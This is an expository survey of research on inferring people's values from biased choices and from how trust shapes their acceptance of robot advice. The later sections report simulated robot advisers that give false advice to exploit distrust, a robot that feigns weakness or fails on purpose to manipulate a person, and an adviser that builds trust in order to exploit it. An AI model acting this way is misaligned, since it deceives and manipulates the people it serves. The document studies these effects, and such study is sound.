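| Illusion of control, *n* = 2 | 0.54 |
| Same formula, *n* = 0.1 | 0.66 |
| Compressed losses, any *c* | 0.68 |
| Optimism, ω = 0.3 | 0.87 |

An observer who sees somebody walk in unprotected can conclude that *w* is below 0.59 if the person is unbiased, but only that it is below 0.87 if they are this optimistic.

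Changing the sum models a person who judges an experience by its best moment and neglects how long it lasts. Changing the discounting models several kinds of short-sighted people. One has a discount factor γ that is too low, and in the two-site search the cautious person deploys at once if γ is below 0.69. Another performs only *h* Bellman updates, so they care equally about everything within *h* steps and ignore anything later. A third discounts hyperbolically, which means steeply over the near future and less steeply further out.

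Real people presumably combine these biases, and Chan and colleagues expect that some biases have yet to be discovered. They offer their catalogue as a systematic survey, not as a theory of the mind.

### How a known bias can help the observer

In the two-site search, perfect planners all go into the first site unprotected, so their choice there carries no information about *w*. People who plan one step ahead deploy at the first site exactly when *w* is above 0.59. An observer who sees only the first site and knows the person is short-sighted therefore learns more about *w* than they would from watching a perfect planner.

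A common score for such inferences is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to the true answer. An observer at even odds between *w* = 0.3 and *w* = 0.8 has a log loss of 0.69. If people choose noisily with κ = 1, seeing the first choice of a one-step planner brings the average down to 0.08. Seeing the first choice of someone who considers both sites brings it down only to 0.64. (The far-sighted person would give themselves away at the second site, if the observer were still there.)

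Chan and colleagues tested how general this is in the same 20 random worlds they used for noisy choosers. Each world had ten situations and two actions, and each action led at random to one of two next situations. Three of the situations paid a reward on leaving, each at one of four levels, giving 64 possible reward settings. Simulated people acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps, and an observer who knew the type and strength of their bias computed the exact posterior. With enough data, every type of bias except the loss-averse one had at least one strength at which the observer inferred the rewards better than from a perfect chooser. Chan and colleagues had expected perfect choosers to be the most informative. At 30 steps, the most informative people were optimists with ω = 3.16, followed by people with *n* = 0.1 in the illusion-of-control formula and noisy choosers with κ = 10.

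This comparison used the best strength of each bias. Many other strengths made inference worse, especially the extreme ones. The second-ranked bias also has a misleading name, because with *n* = 0.1 people treat the possible outcomes as almost equally likely, which is closer to ignoring the odds than to feeling in control of them.

They explain the result with mutual information. Write θ for the unknown reward setting and π for the person's policy, the complete list of their choice probabilities in every situation. Then

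$$I(\theta;\pi) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid \pi)$$

*H*(θ) is the entropy of the prior, which is the average log loss of an observer who knows only the prior. *H*(θ | π) is the average log loss of an observer who also knows the policy and how the person produces it. The difference is the most that any inference method could reduce average log loss by using the policy. Many reward settings can have the same best policy, in which case a perfect chooser's policy does not distinguish between them.

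Their proof about noisy choosers uses a single situation with two options. One option gives a reward of θ, a whole number from 1 to *N*, and the other gives no reward. A perfect chooser always takes the first, whatever θ is, so the mutual information between θ and the policy is zero. A noisy chooser takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−κθ)), which is different for every θ, so the policy identifies θ and the mutual information is log *N* if all values of θ are equally likely at the start. But an observer sees only choices and has to estimate the policy from them. At κ = 1, someone with θ = 5 takes the option with no reward 0.67% of the time, and someone with θ = 6 does so 0.25% of the time. On average, it would take more than a thousand choices for the evidence to favour the correct value over the other by 20 to 1.

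The driving experiment shows the effect in a less artificial setting. A simulated driver wants to merge into the right-hand lane, where two slower cars are travelling, while keeping to a target speed. The weight the driver gives to that speed is unknown and has four possible values. The driver plans a few steps ahead, takes the first step and plans again.

| Planning horizon (steps) | Log loss |
|---|---|
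| 3 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 0.824 |
| 7 | 1.383 |

At horizon 7 the observer learned almost nothing, since guessing evenly among the four weights already gives a log loss of log 4, or 1.386. This was because all four drivers merged between the two cars in a similar way. At horizons 3 and 5, drivers who put enough weight on speed left the road to overtake the car in front. The loss at horizon 3 was 0.690, about what the observer would get by ruling out two of the four weights and guessing evenly between the others.

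A different inference method gave the same ranking. It recovered the direction of the reward weights almost exactly at horizon 3 (a cosine similarity of 0.999, where 1 is perfect) but badly at horizon 7 (0.350). The difference in driving performance was smaller. A car that followed the inferred weights scored 0.939 at horizon 3 and 0.856 at horizon 7, on a scale where driving straight ahead at constant speed scores 0 and the best possible drive scores 1. The researchers started this method's search from the true weights, which an observer of a real driver would not know.

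These results involved no human participants and assumed that the observer knew the bias. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, but did not test this. The benefit disappears if the observer assumes the wrong bias. In their simulations, an observer who treated biased choices as merely noisy could do worse than one who made no inference at all.

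### Inferring the limit together with the values

An observer who does not know how far ahead a person looks can treat that as one more unknown. In the two-site search there are then four hypotheses, two weights combined with two planning depths. With equal priors and κ = 1, one choice at the first site changes them as follows:

| *w* | Sites considered | Prior | After deploying | After going in unprotected |
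|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | first only | 25% | 84.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.8 | both | 25% | 14.5% | 29.3% |
| 0.3 | first only | 25% | 0.6% | 34.9% |
| 0.3 | both | 25% | 0.6% | 34.9% |

If the person deploys the robot, the observer concludes that the person is almost certainly cautious and probably short-sighted. If the person goes in unprotected, the observer still assigns a 30% probability to *w* = 0.8, because a cautious person might be saving the robot. An observer who assumed the person was short-sighted would assign it 2.6%.

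*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) applies this kind of joint inference to people who discount hyperbolically and may have false beliefs. A hyperbolic discounter divides a reward's value by 1 + *k*ℓ, where ℓ is the delay and *k* sets how strongly the person discounts. With *k* = 1 and delays in days, the person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow (which counts as $55), but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. By day 30, they prefer the $100.

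In their model the expected utility of an action, seen from ℓ steps away, is

$$EU_\ell(s,a) = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+k\ell} + E\big[EU_{\ell+1}(s',a')\big]$$

where *U* is the utility gained on the spot and *a′* is the next action. People differ in how they expect to choose *a′*. A naive person assumes that their future self will weigh things as they do today. A sophisticated person knows that whatever is close at hand will tempt their future self, and plans around it. Both then choose noisily among the actions.

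Suppose that the time cost of protection falls at once, the cost of an injury falls one step later, and *k* = 2. At the door, the cautious person compares a cost of 2 with a cost of 5.6/3 = 1.87 and goes in unprotected. One step earlier, while loading the van, they compared 2/3 = 0.67 with 5.6/5 = 1.12 and intended to use the robot. A naive person therefore brings the robot but leaves it in the van. If we ignore noise and the trouble of loading, this happens only when *w* is between 0.70 and 0.81. Below that range, the person would not have brought the robot, and above it, they would have used it. An observer who knows *k* can therefore learn a lot about *w* from seeing that the person brought the robot but didn't use it.

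Evans and colleagues give the example of a woman walking to a vegetarian café for lunch who passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. If she knows what is open, the model allows two explanations. Either her choices are very noisy, or she is naive and prefers the café, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts. Another walker takes a long detour that avoids the doughnut shop. This walker may be sophisticated and avoiding temptation, or may have been heading for a noodle shop on that route without knowing it was closed.

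The researchers then showed people the same walks. The 120 participants who had already seen the walker go to the café twice rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. Other participants, who had neither that background nor any assurance that the walker was well informed, more often suggested a false belief or a simple preference. In a third experiment, the walker chose the doughnut chain twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of 50 participants agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points. That result is compatible with an even split, but it is still some evidence that people do not just count choices, since a count would have favoured the doughnut chain. These experiments compare the model with other people's guesses. The walker was fictional, so there were no real preferences to check the guesses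 against, and the researchers list finding a better standard among their priorities.

### False beliefs about what actions do

A person may know where everything is but misjudge the effects of their own actions, like a driver who brakes too late on ice. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) treat such a person's choices as nearly perfect given their mistaken beliefs about what their actions do. They keep the noisy choice rule for sequences but replace the true transition probabilities with the ones the person believes.

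The observer now has the harder task of inferring both the imaginary world and the person's goals from the same behaviour. At the door, the false belief is about the threat, and the log-odds of protection are 10κ*w*(1 + *d̂*) − 10κ, where *d̂* is the threat probability the person believes in. Only the product *w*(1 + *d̂*) matters, so someone with *w* = 0.75 who believes in a threat probability of 0.2 behaves like someone with *w* ≈ 0.53 who believes in 0.7.

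Reddy and colleagues distinguish people's beliefs from their values by watching them pursue goals that the observer already knows. Suppose a trainer asks a person to practise as if *w* were 0.8, and the person takes protection 40% of the time. At κ = 1, this implies *d̂* = 0.2. If the person then takes protection 27% of the time on their own missions, the observer can use this estimate to calculate that *w* is 0.75. An observer who assumed that the person believed the true figure would get 0.53 and wrongly conclude that the person was in a hurry.

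Knowing one goal may not be enough to infer a person's beliefs. If someone steers towards a target, their behaviour is consistent with believing that every possible action leads there. To rule out such explanations, the researchers use several training goals. They also sometimes consider only beliefs in which the person expects an action to do what some other action really does, like a player who has mixed up two buttons.

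In a simulated grid, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the rewards of people with false beliefs. It succeeded once Reddy and colleagues supplied those beliefs, which they had learned from tasks with known goals. Estimating beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues connect this result to a 2017 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot determine both a person's rationality and their rewards.

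In the test with people, 12 participants played a video game in which they tried to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often and played as though they underestimated gravity. Their play was best explained by a belief that the game was slower than it really was. The researchers then added an assistant that worked out where each player expected a command to take the craft, and issued the command that would take it there. Players succeeded significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7.

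Nobody can observe a player's true beliefs, so Reddy and colleagues treat the improvement as evidence for the beliefs they inferred. This evidence is indirect, and the assistant also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which might make landing easier whatever the player believes. The players' goal was known from the start, so only the simulation tested whether inferred beliefs help to recover values.

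### Planning that stops early

People often act before they have finished planning. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who searches for a plan until a random budget runs out, follows the most promising partial plan, and then searches again. The search is noisy, but the person carries out the resulting plan faithfully. To infer the person's goal, an observer keeps several hypotheses, each a goal with a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that match the person's actions.

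This lets the observer recognise a goal from a failed attempt. In one puzzle, a player walks through a maze to collect one of three gems, and each key works only once. A player who wants the blue gem uses their only key on the first of two doors and gets stuck. A perfect planner with that goal would never do this, but one with a small planning budget easily might, because the first door brings them closer to the gem.

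The noisy choice rule is also poor at inferring goals when people turn back. A player might pick up a key, walk towards the yellow gem, then reverse to fetch a second key that only the blue gem requires. Because the rule assumes noise at every step, it makes an undone step fairly probable, so an observer using the rule still favours yellow after the player has turned round. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to guess the goals in ten such walks. Across the ten, their model's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the average human guess, compared with 0.51 for the noisy choice rule. As with the lunch walks, these figures measure agreement with human observers, and there were only eight.

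The results were closer when the methods were scored against the true goals of simulated players. The noisy-choice method could not finish its calculations on most of the puzzles, so the researchers let one version of it see all the walks in advance. Three-quarters of the way through a walk, this version identified the right goal more often than the researchers' own method, which needed no preview, in all four domains. With real players, the researchers' method identified the right goal for 79% of walks in the gem maze and 73% of attempts at a word puzzle. Its weakness was that it had to assume a rule of thumb by which players judge which moves look promising. When simulated players used a cruder rule than the one assumed, accuracy in the word puzzle fell from 87% to 43%.

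Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fixed the distribution of search budgets in advance. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer it. For a person in situation *s* with an unknown budget *b*, the likelihood is

$$P(a \mid s, w) = \sum_b P(b)\,P(a \mid s, w, b)$$

and the observer fits both the weights and the distribution *P*(*b*). This could be very slow, because the observer has to run the person's planning once for every budget. The researchers get round it by considering only planning methods that can stop at any moment with a usable answer. A search to depth 20 passes through depths 1 to 19 on the way, so one long run supplies every term in the sum.

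They argue that the noisy choice rule cannot do this because its probabilities depend only on how good each action really is. For example, two mazes might have the same prizes at the same distances, but the route to the better prize might be harder to find in the second. Someone with a limited budget may settle for the lesser prize in the second maze, but the rule gives the same probabilities in both.

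For five simulated people with budgets ranging from 1 to 20 steps, Jacob and colleagues predicted 44% of the next moves in a maze, compared with 20% for the noisy choice rule. Because they recovered the budgets almost perfectly, they attribute the remaining errors, more than half of all predictions, to mistakes in the inferred rewards. Values were therefore harder to infer than planning limits, even when the observer had the right kind of planner.

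The gains on human data were slight. In a game where one player describes a colour for another to pick out, inferred budgets gave an accuracy of 84.0% when the researchers grouped players by skill, against 83.9% for an inferred κ. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, the budgets did worse, with 82.7% against 83.5%. In chess, predictions using inferred budgets were correct for 44.2% of moves, against 43.8% for the best rival method. The inferred budgets were plausible, since they were larger for stronger chess players and for players who faced stronger opponents or had more time per move. But chess players' goal is to win, so these results are evidence only about how people think, not about what they value.

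### Forgetting and inattention

In most of these models the person remembers everything they have seen. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) adds forgetting. Its simulated person starts in the corridor of a T-shaped maze, can look into a room at the bottom to see an object, and has to walk to the arm of the T that contains the same object. At every step, each memory of the object disappears with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.4, a single memory lasts three steps only 22% of the time.

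The person then acts as well as anyone could with that memory. With perfect recall, they look once and go straight to the right arm. At a forgetting rate of 0.4, they look for longer to store several memories of the object. At 0.7, they forget on the way and go back to check, and at 1 they skip the room and guess. An observer who ignored memory would think the second trip was a random mistake.

Zhu and colleagues inferred the rate of forgetting from up to 100 steps of behaviour. The final error, averaged over true rates from 0 to 1, was about 0.009, and the first 45 steps removed 90% of the initial error. Some rates were hard to tell apart for a while. For example, when the true rate was 0.4, 0.6 also seemed plausible. They then trained a simulated assistant, which learned to leave people with good memories alone, to remind moderately forgetful people of what they had seen, and to tell the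 most forgetful which way to go.

The observer in this study knew the person's goal, the layout of the maze and the way memories fade. It had to infer only one number, which describes a limit of the person's memory rather than something they value. The simulated people also adapted to their own forgetfulness by going back to check. Someone who overrates their memory would not do this, much as Evans and colleagues' naive walker does not avoid the doughnut shop. An observer who relied on return trips would probably underestimate how much such a person forgets.

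People can also fail to notice part of what is at stake. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) draws on research in which people plan using a simplified picture of a task, and attention biases that picture. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives a person a separate κ for each feature of the reward, which in the door example would be health and time. A hurried person with κ = 1 for health and κ = 0.1 for time takes protection in 80% of cases, because they barely register the delay. The paper's robot directs the person's attention to features that the first demonstrations left unclear, then asks for new demonstrations. It assumes that the reward is the same in both sets and only the κ values differ. So if the hurried person stops deploying the armoured robot as soon as someone mentions the delay, the observer can attribute the earlier choices to inattention.

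The same concern has come up in training language models on human ratings. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects to earlier methods that fit one κ to a whole type of feedback, because a rater's bias can depend on the particular answers they are shown. The paper therefore ties the bias to the individual response. A rater might judge two short answers soundly and still be swayed by the length of a third. Lowering κ for a suspect comparison makes it count for less, but it still counts in favour of the answer the rater picked. To count it in favour of the other answer, the observer would need a model of which way length sways people.

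## How distrust enters the model of choice

So far, the person at the door has decided alone. When a robot advises them, as in the missions that Bhat and colleagues simulated, an observer also needs to know how likely the person was to simply follow the advice. Researchers usually model this likelihood as depending on how much the person trusts the robot.

### Misuse and disuse

Some operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty made the opposite mistake. When their automated navigation system malfunctioned, they failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) describe such cases using two terms from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is relying on it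 too little, for instance after a run of false alarms.

Distrust is only one possible cause of disuse. Parasuraman and Riley also list mental workload and risk among the influences on whether people use automation, and they warn that large differences between individuals make use hard to predict. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) adds that operators may not notice that they have a choice, or may misjudge how useful each option is. Formal models of disuse omit most of these factors and represent trust as a single number.

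"Disuse" has a more neutral meaning in the formal models than in human-factors research, where it is a failure because the operator gives up a benefit. In the models, someone who disuses an adviser decides for themselves, which is sensible if the adviser is unreliable or has different values.

### Attitude and behaviour

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human–Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) adopts Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, and it can vary while the attitude stays the same. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019), Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues asked people to watch a robot clear a table and decide, object by object, whether to stop it. People with little trust in the robot still let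 it pick up plastic bottles, since dropping one would do no harm, but tended to stop it when it reached for a wine glass.

*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) therefore uses two separate models. A trust dynamics model describes how experience changes trust, and a trust-behaviour model describes what a person with a given level of trust will do. An observer who wants to infer values needs the first to estimate trust, *t*, before each choice and the second to calculate the likelihood of the choice given *t*.

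### How experience changes trust

Guo and Yang represent trust by a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the numbers between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β (this β has nothing to do with the rationality coefficient):

$$t \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta), \qquad E[t] = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Each time the adviser succeeds, α grows by a fixed amount *v*ₛ, and each time it fails, β grows by *v*_f. The starting values and increments differ from person to person.

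Bhat and colleagues count advice as a success if the advised action was at least as good as the alternative, judged by the person's own reward and given what turned out to be inside. When there is a threat, taking protection lowers the reward by 10(1 − *w*) through lost time, and going without lowers it by 10*w* through injury, so protection is better for anyone with *w* above 0.5. When there is no threat, protection wastes time, so going without is better for everyone who cares about time at all. Advice to take protection therefore always fails for the hurried person (*w* = 0.3). Even with a gunman inside, they would lose 7 by taking protection and only 3 by going without.

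Suppose the adviser recommends protection at four sites, and the cautious person and the hurried person both start with α = β = 20. A success adds 10 and a failure adds 20, the increments that Guo, Shi and Yang used.

| After site | Threat inside | Trust, *w* = 0.8 | Trust, *w* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 20/40 = 0.50 | 20/40 = 0.50 |
| 1 | yes | 30/50 = 0.60 | 20/60 = 0.33 |
| 2 | no | 30/70 = 0.43 | 20/80 = 0.25 |
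| 3 | yes | 40/80 = 0.50 | 20/100 = 0.20 |
| 4 | yes | 50/90 = 0.56 | 20/120 = 0.17 |

Both people heard the same advice and saw the same threats. Their trust differs only because they value health differently. Whether this difference appears depends on how the model defines success. Guo, Shi and Yang count advice as a success whenever it matches the presence of a threat, and under that definition the hurried person's trust would follow the same path as the cautious person's.

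The cautious person enters the first and fourth sites with the same trust, 0.50, but a success raises it by 0.10 at the first and only 0.06 at the fourth. As α and β grow, each new experience counts for less. If the advice succeeds with a constant probability *r*, trust eventually settles at

$$\frac{r\,v_s}{r\,v_s + (1-r)\,v_f}$$

At the door, *r* depends on the advice, the chance of a threat and the person's values:

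| Advice at every site | Chance of a threat | Long-run trust, *w* = 0.8 | Long-run trust, *w* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | 0.7 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Protection | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0 |
| No protection | 0.7 | 0.18 | 1 |
| No protection | 0.3 | 0.54 | 1 |

In the second row, good advice leaves trust at 0.18, lower than the 0.54 that bad advice would have produced. This is because, at a threat probability of 0.3, protection is still the better choice for the cautious person, with an expected reward of −2 against −2.4, but it turns out to be unnecessary 70% of the time.

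Bhat and colleagues found the same effect in their simulations. When the person and the adviser were both extremely risk-averse, trust was generally very low even though their values agreed, because the adviser maximised expected reward and the person judged it by results. Disagreement over values mattered most when threats were common. At a threat probability of 0.7, a risk-averse person ended the mission with very little trust in a risk-taking adviser, whereas at 0.3 the person lost much less trust. The table suggests that this is because advice to go in unprotected usually turns out well when threats are rare, even for a cautious person.

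Guo and Yang tested the Beta model on data from 39 people, who each rated their trust in a set of threat-detecting drones after each of 100 trials. They gave the model each person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that. Its typical error (root mean square) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models, which they had adapted to use the same data. For most people, *v*_f was larger than *v*ₛ, but a success can still change trust more than a failure. After the fourth site in the example, a success would raise the hurried person's trust by 0.06 and a failure would lower it by 0.02, because that trust is already low.

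The model did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang called one group "oscillators" because their trust swung up and down. Another group, the "disbelievers", reported very low trust throughout, no matter how well the drones performed.

### What a distrustful person does

In Chen and colleagues' model, distrust is a belief that the robot will fail. With *S*(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)), the function that the noisy choice rule gives for two options when κ = 1, the model has two steps:

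$$b = S(g\,\theta + h)$$

$$P(\text{let the robot act}) = S\big(b\,r_{\text{success}} + (1-b)\,r_{\text{failure}}\big)$$

Here θ is the person's trust on a questionnaire scale from 1 to 7, *b* is their belief that the robot will succeed, and the researchers fit *g* and *h* separately for each type of object. Stopping the robot earns a reward of 0. Letting it try earns 1 for success and 0 for failure with a bottle, and 3 for success and −9 for failure with the wine glass. In the model, someone who thinks the robot has a 50% chance of success lets it take the bottle 62% of the time and the glass 5% of the time. Someone who thinks it has a 90% chance lets it take the bottle 71% of the time and the glass 86% of the time. Distrust therefore affects the choice more when more is at stake, as it did for the people who watched the robot.

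Including trust improved the fit only slightly. The log-likelihood was −153.4, compared with −156.4 for a model in which *b* never changed, and the trust model had several more parameters to adjust.

Guo, Shi and Yang's disuse model is simpler. The person follows the advice with a probability that rises with trust (in their simulations, it equals the mean of *t*) and otherwise acts on their own judgement. In the simulations, a person acting on their own judgement wears protective gear with a probability equal to the reported chance of a threat. This probability doesn't depend on how much they care about health or time, so an observer who knows *t* and uses this version of disuse as the likelihood can learn nothing about *w* from the choice.

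The same is true of their reverse psychology model. The person again follows the advice with probability *t*, but does the opposite with probability 1 − *t*. A person with no trust is then as predictable as one with complete trust. Guo and colleagues support this model with one study of how people deal with each other, which is weak evidence for how people treat robots.

Bhat and colleagues keep the disuse model but replace the person's own judgement with the noisy choice rule. Let *p* be the probability that the person would choose the advised action if left alone. Then

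$$P(\text{accept}) = t + (1-t)\,p$$

$$P(\text{refuse}) = (1-t)(1-p)$$

In the bounded rationality disuse model, the person accepts the advice outright with probability *t*. With probability 1 − *t* they decide for themselves, and refuse only if they prefer the other option. Because the choice probabilities are linear in *t*, an observer who is unsure of the level of trust can use its mean, α/(α + β), to predict a single choice.

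Suppose the adviser recommends protection at *d* = 0.7, and κ = 1. The models give these probabilities that the person takes it:

| Trust | Reverse psychology, any *w* | Guo and colleagues' disuse, any *w* | Bounded rationality disuse, *w* = 0.8 | Bounded rationality disuse, *w* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70% | 97.3% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 85% | 98.7% | 50.4% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 97% | 99.7% | 90.1% |

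In the bounded rationality disuse model, a person with no trust still agrees with the adviser with probability *p*. For the cautious person, *p* is 97.3%, so an observer who measured trust by counting agreements would think this person trusted the adviser almost completely. The person's values now affect the likelihood, at least when trust is low. At a trust of 0.9, the cautious person and the hurried person behave much alike.

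### When false advice pays

A trust-behaviour model also affects how the adviser behaves if the adviser plans with it. Suppose its reward would be higher if the person took protection. Under reverse psychology, recommending protection rather than recommending against it changes the probability that the person takes it by

$$t - (1-t) = 2t - 1$$

This is negative when *t* is below 0.5, so an adviser that looks only at the next choice does better by recommending the opposite of what it favours. At a trust of 0.33, honest advice gets the person to take protection 33% of the time and false advice 67% of the time. Under either version of disuse, the change is

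$$\big[t + (1-t)p\big] - (1-t)p = t$$

where *p* is the chance that the person would take protection if left alone. This is never negative, so false advice never helps with the next choice.

Guo and colleagues studied a robot adviser that plans for a whole mission. The robot and a person search 15 sites, and at each one the robot recommends whether to wear heavy protective gear. The robot's estimate of the threat is usually better than the person's. The researchers calculated the robot's best advice for each level of trust, including how the advice would affect trust at later sites.

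Under reverse psychology, where a person who distrusts the robot does the opposite of what it advises, the best plan was honest when trust was high and dishonest when trust was low. Dishonesty reinforced itself because false advice usually turns out wrong, which lowers trust further and makes the person do the opposite more reliably. Very low trust was worth nearly as much to the robot as very high trust. When trust was near 0.5, the best plan leaned towards false advice, because failures change trust faster than successes do.

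To correct this, the researchers added a reward for gaining trust. At site *k*, advice that matches whether a threat is present earns an extra 80/(1 + exp(0.5*k*)), which is about 30 at the first site and almost nothing at the last. By comparison, the right choice about the gear is worth between 44 and 49 at a single site. With this reward, the best advice was honest at most levels of trust, including slightly below 0.5, while several sites remained. At the last site, the best advice was still dishonest if trust was low.

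When the robot assumed disuse, its best advice was honest even without any extra reward. High trust was valuable because it let the person benefit from the robot's better information. When the researchers had the robot plan as if the person's information were better, low trust became more valuable, because the team did better if the person ignored the robot.

They then ran 10,000 simulated missions for each combination of assumptions. The results below are for an accurate robot and a person whose trust started at 0.33. Scores are negative because they add up losses of health and time.

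| Robot assumes | Extra reward for trust | Person actually follows | Average score | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse psychology | no | reverse psychology | −768 | 0.22 |
| Reverse psychology | yes | reverse psychology | −833 | 0.35 |
| Reverse psychology | no | disuse | −809 | 0.22 |
| Reverse psychology | yes | disuse | −763 | 0.35 |
| Disuse | no | disuse | −711 | 0.48 |
| Disuse | no | reverse psychology | −878 | 0.48 |

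False advice worked well on people who really did the opposite of what the robot recommended. They even scored better than similar people who started with a trust of 0.67, who scored −798. The extra reward made their results worse and left trust barely higher than at the start. The extra reward helped when the robot wrongly assumed reverse psychology and the person was simply ignoring its advice. For people who started at 0.67 and did follow reverse psychology, the extra reward lowered the score only slightly, from −798 to −801.

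Guo and colleagues argue that false advice could eventually lead people to stop using the robot. Their simulated people could not do that, because the reverse psychology model has no option to ignore the advice.

### Exploiting trust

High trust can also give a robot a reason to mislead people. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, study people who do not know a robot's reward function and try to infer it from the robot's actions. In their example, a person and a robot are setting a table, and each would prefer the other to carry the plates. The robot can carry two plates at a time but brings only one. A trusting person concludes that carrying plates is hard for the robot and brings the next two. The robot's total reward is 2.8, compared with 2.4 if it carried all four plates itself. The person's reward falls from 4 to 2.

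Here the person's model of the robot is misspecified, rather than the robot's model of the person. The person assumes that the robot acts as if they already knew its reward function, so they overlook the possibility that it is acting to influence them. In one of the cases that Losey and Sadigh calculated, the person had good reason at the start to think that carrying was easy for the robot, and the robot fooled a trusting person but not one who allowed for strategic behaviour. The effect also appeared in a small study, where volunteers who shared control of a simulated pendulum with a robot did more of the balancing when the robot deliberately unbalanced the pendulum at the start.

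This can happen even when the robot and the person share the same reward, as they did in Chen and colleagues' study. When the robot was likely to drop the wine glass and the person trusted it too much, its best plan was to fail with the plastic bottles on purpose. This lowered the person's trust and made them more likely to step in before the robot reached the glass.

### The case for bounded rationality disuse

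In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), Bhat, Lyons and colleagues say they chose the bounded rationality disuse model over reverse psychology because it removes the problem of trust manipulation, provided that the robot's and the person's values agree. They say the robot's reward function then does not need an extra term for gaining trust.

In the running example, an adviser gains much more from being trusted when its values differ from the person's. Suppose the person is cautious and κ = 1. If the adviser also has *w* = 0.8, its expected reward is −2.10 when the person ignores it and −2 when the person always follows its advice. Complete trust adds only 0.10 per site, because the person would nearly always have chosen protection anyway. If the adviser has *w* = 0.3, its expected reward is −6.87 when the person ignores it and −2.1 when the person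 always follows its advice, so complete trust adds 4.77 per site. That adviser could gain by recommending protection for a while, against its own values, to build trust, and then using that trust to serve its own values.

Bhat and colleagues do not prove that agreement is enough, and it may not be. At a threat probability of 0.3, an adviser with *w* = 0.8 could win more of the cautious person's trust by recommending the worse option, which turns out well 70% of the time. If later sites were dangerous enough and the adviser had much better information about them, the extra trust might justify the worse recommendation. Agreement is also hard to guarantee while the robot is still learning what the person values, and Bhat and colleagues use the model for that learning.

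Their argument is about how robots would behave if they planned with the model, so it is not evidence that distrustful people fall back on their own noisy judgement. An observer who wants to infer values needs the model that best describes people. If some people do the opposite of what they are told, assuming disuse will keep the robot's recommendations honest but give the wrong likelihood. When the hurried person has no trust and the adviser recommends going in unprotected, reverse psychology predicts that they will take protection every time. Seeing this, an observer who assumed bounded rationality disuse would conclude, by 132 to 1, that they were cautious.

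## What accepted and refused advice reveals about values

The bounded rationality disuse model gives the probabilities of accepting and refusing advice for each value of *w*, so an observer can use them as likelihoods in Bayes' rule to infer *w*.

### The two update rules

Let *b*ᵢ(*w*) be the observer's belief about *w* before site *i*, *t*ᵢ the person's trust there, and *p*(*w*) the probability that someone with weight *w* would choose the advised option if left alone. Bhat and colleagues use one rule when the person accepts the advice and another when they refuse it:

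$$\text{accepted:}\quad b_{i+1}(w) \propto \big[t_i + (1-t_i)\,p(w)\big]\,b_i(w)$$

$$\text{refused:}\quad b_{i+1}(w) \propto (1-t_i)\big(1-p(w)\big)\,b_i(w)$$

They use the mean of the resulting belief as their estimate of *w*.

At the door, with *d* = 0.7, κ = 1 and advice to take protection, *p* is 0.973 for the cautious person (*w* = 0.8) and 0.0074 for the hurried one (*w* = 0.3). Each choice then has these likelihood ratios:

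| Trust | Acceptance favours *w* = 0.8 by | 1/*t* | Refusal favours *w* = 0.3 by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 132 | no limit | 37 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 10 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 2 | 37 |
| 0.9 | 1.107 | 1.111 | 37 |

These ratios, and all the later figures for people at the door, come from applying the published formulas to the running example. Bhat and colleagues do not report the ratios.

The evidence from acceptance weakens as trust rises, and it never exceeds 1/*t*. To see why, write out the ratio:

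$$\frac{t + (1-t)\,p(0.8)}{t + (1-t)\,p(0.3)} \le \frac{1}{t}$$

The numerator is a probability, so it is at most 1. The denominator is at least *t*, because even someone who dislikes the advice adopts it that often. The same argument works for any two weights, any κ and any threat level.

For a refusal, trust drops out:

$$\frac{(1-t)\big(1-p(0.3)\big)}{(1-t)\big(1-p(0.8)\big)} = \frac{1-p(0.3)}{1-p(0.8)} = \frac{0.9926}{0.0266} \approx 37$$

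In this model, people can refuse advice only when they are deciding for themselves, so a refusal is as informative as the same choice made without an adviser. (At *t* = 1, refusal is impossible and the ratio is 0/0.) At a trust of 0.9, it takes 36 acceptances to outweigh one refusal.

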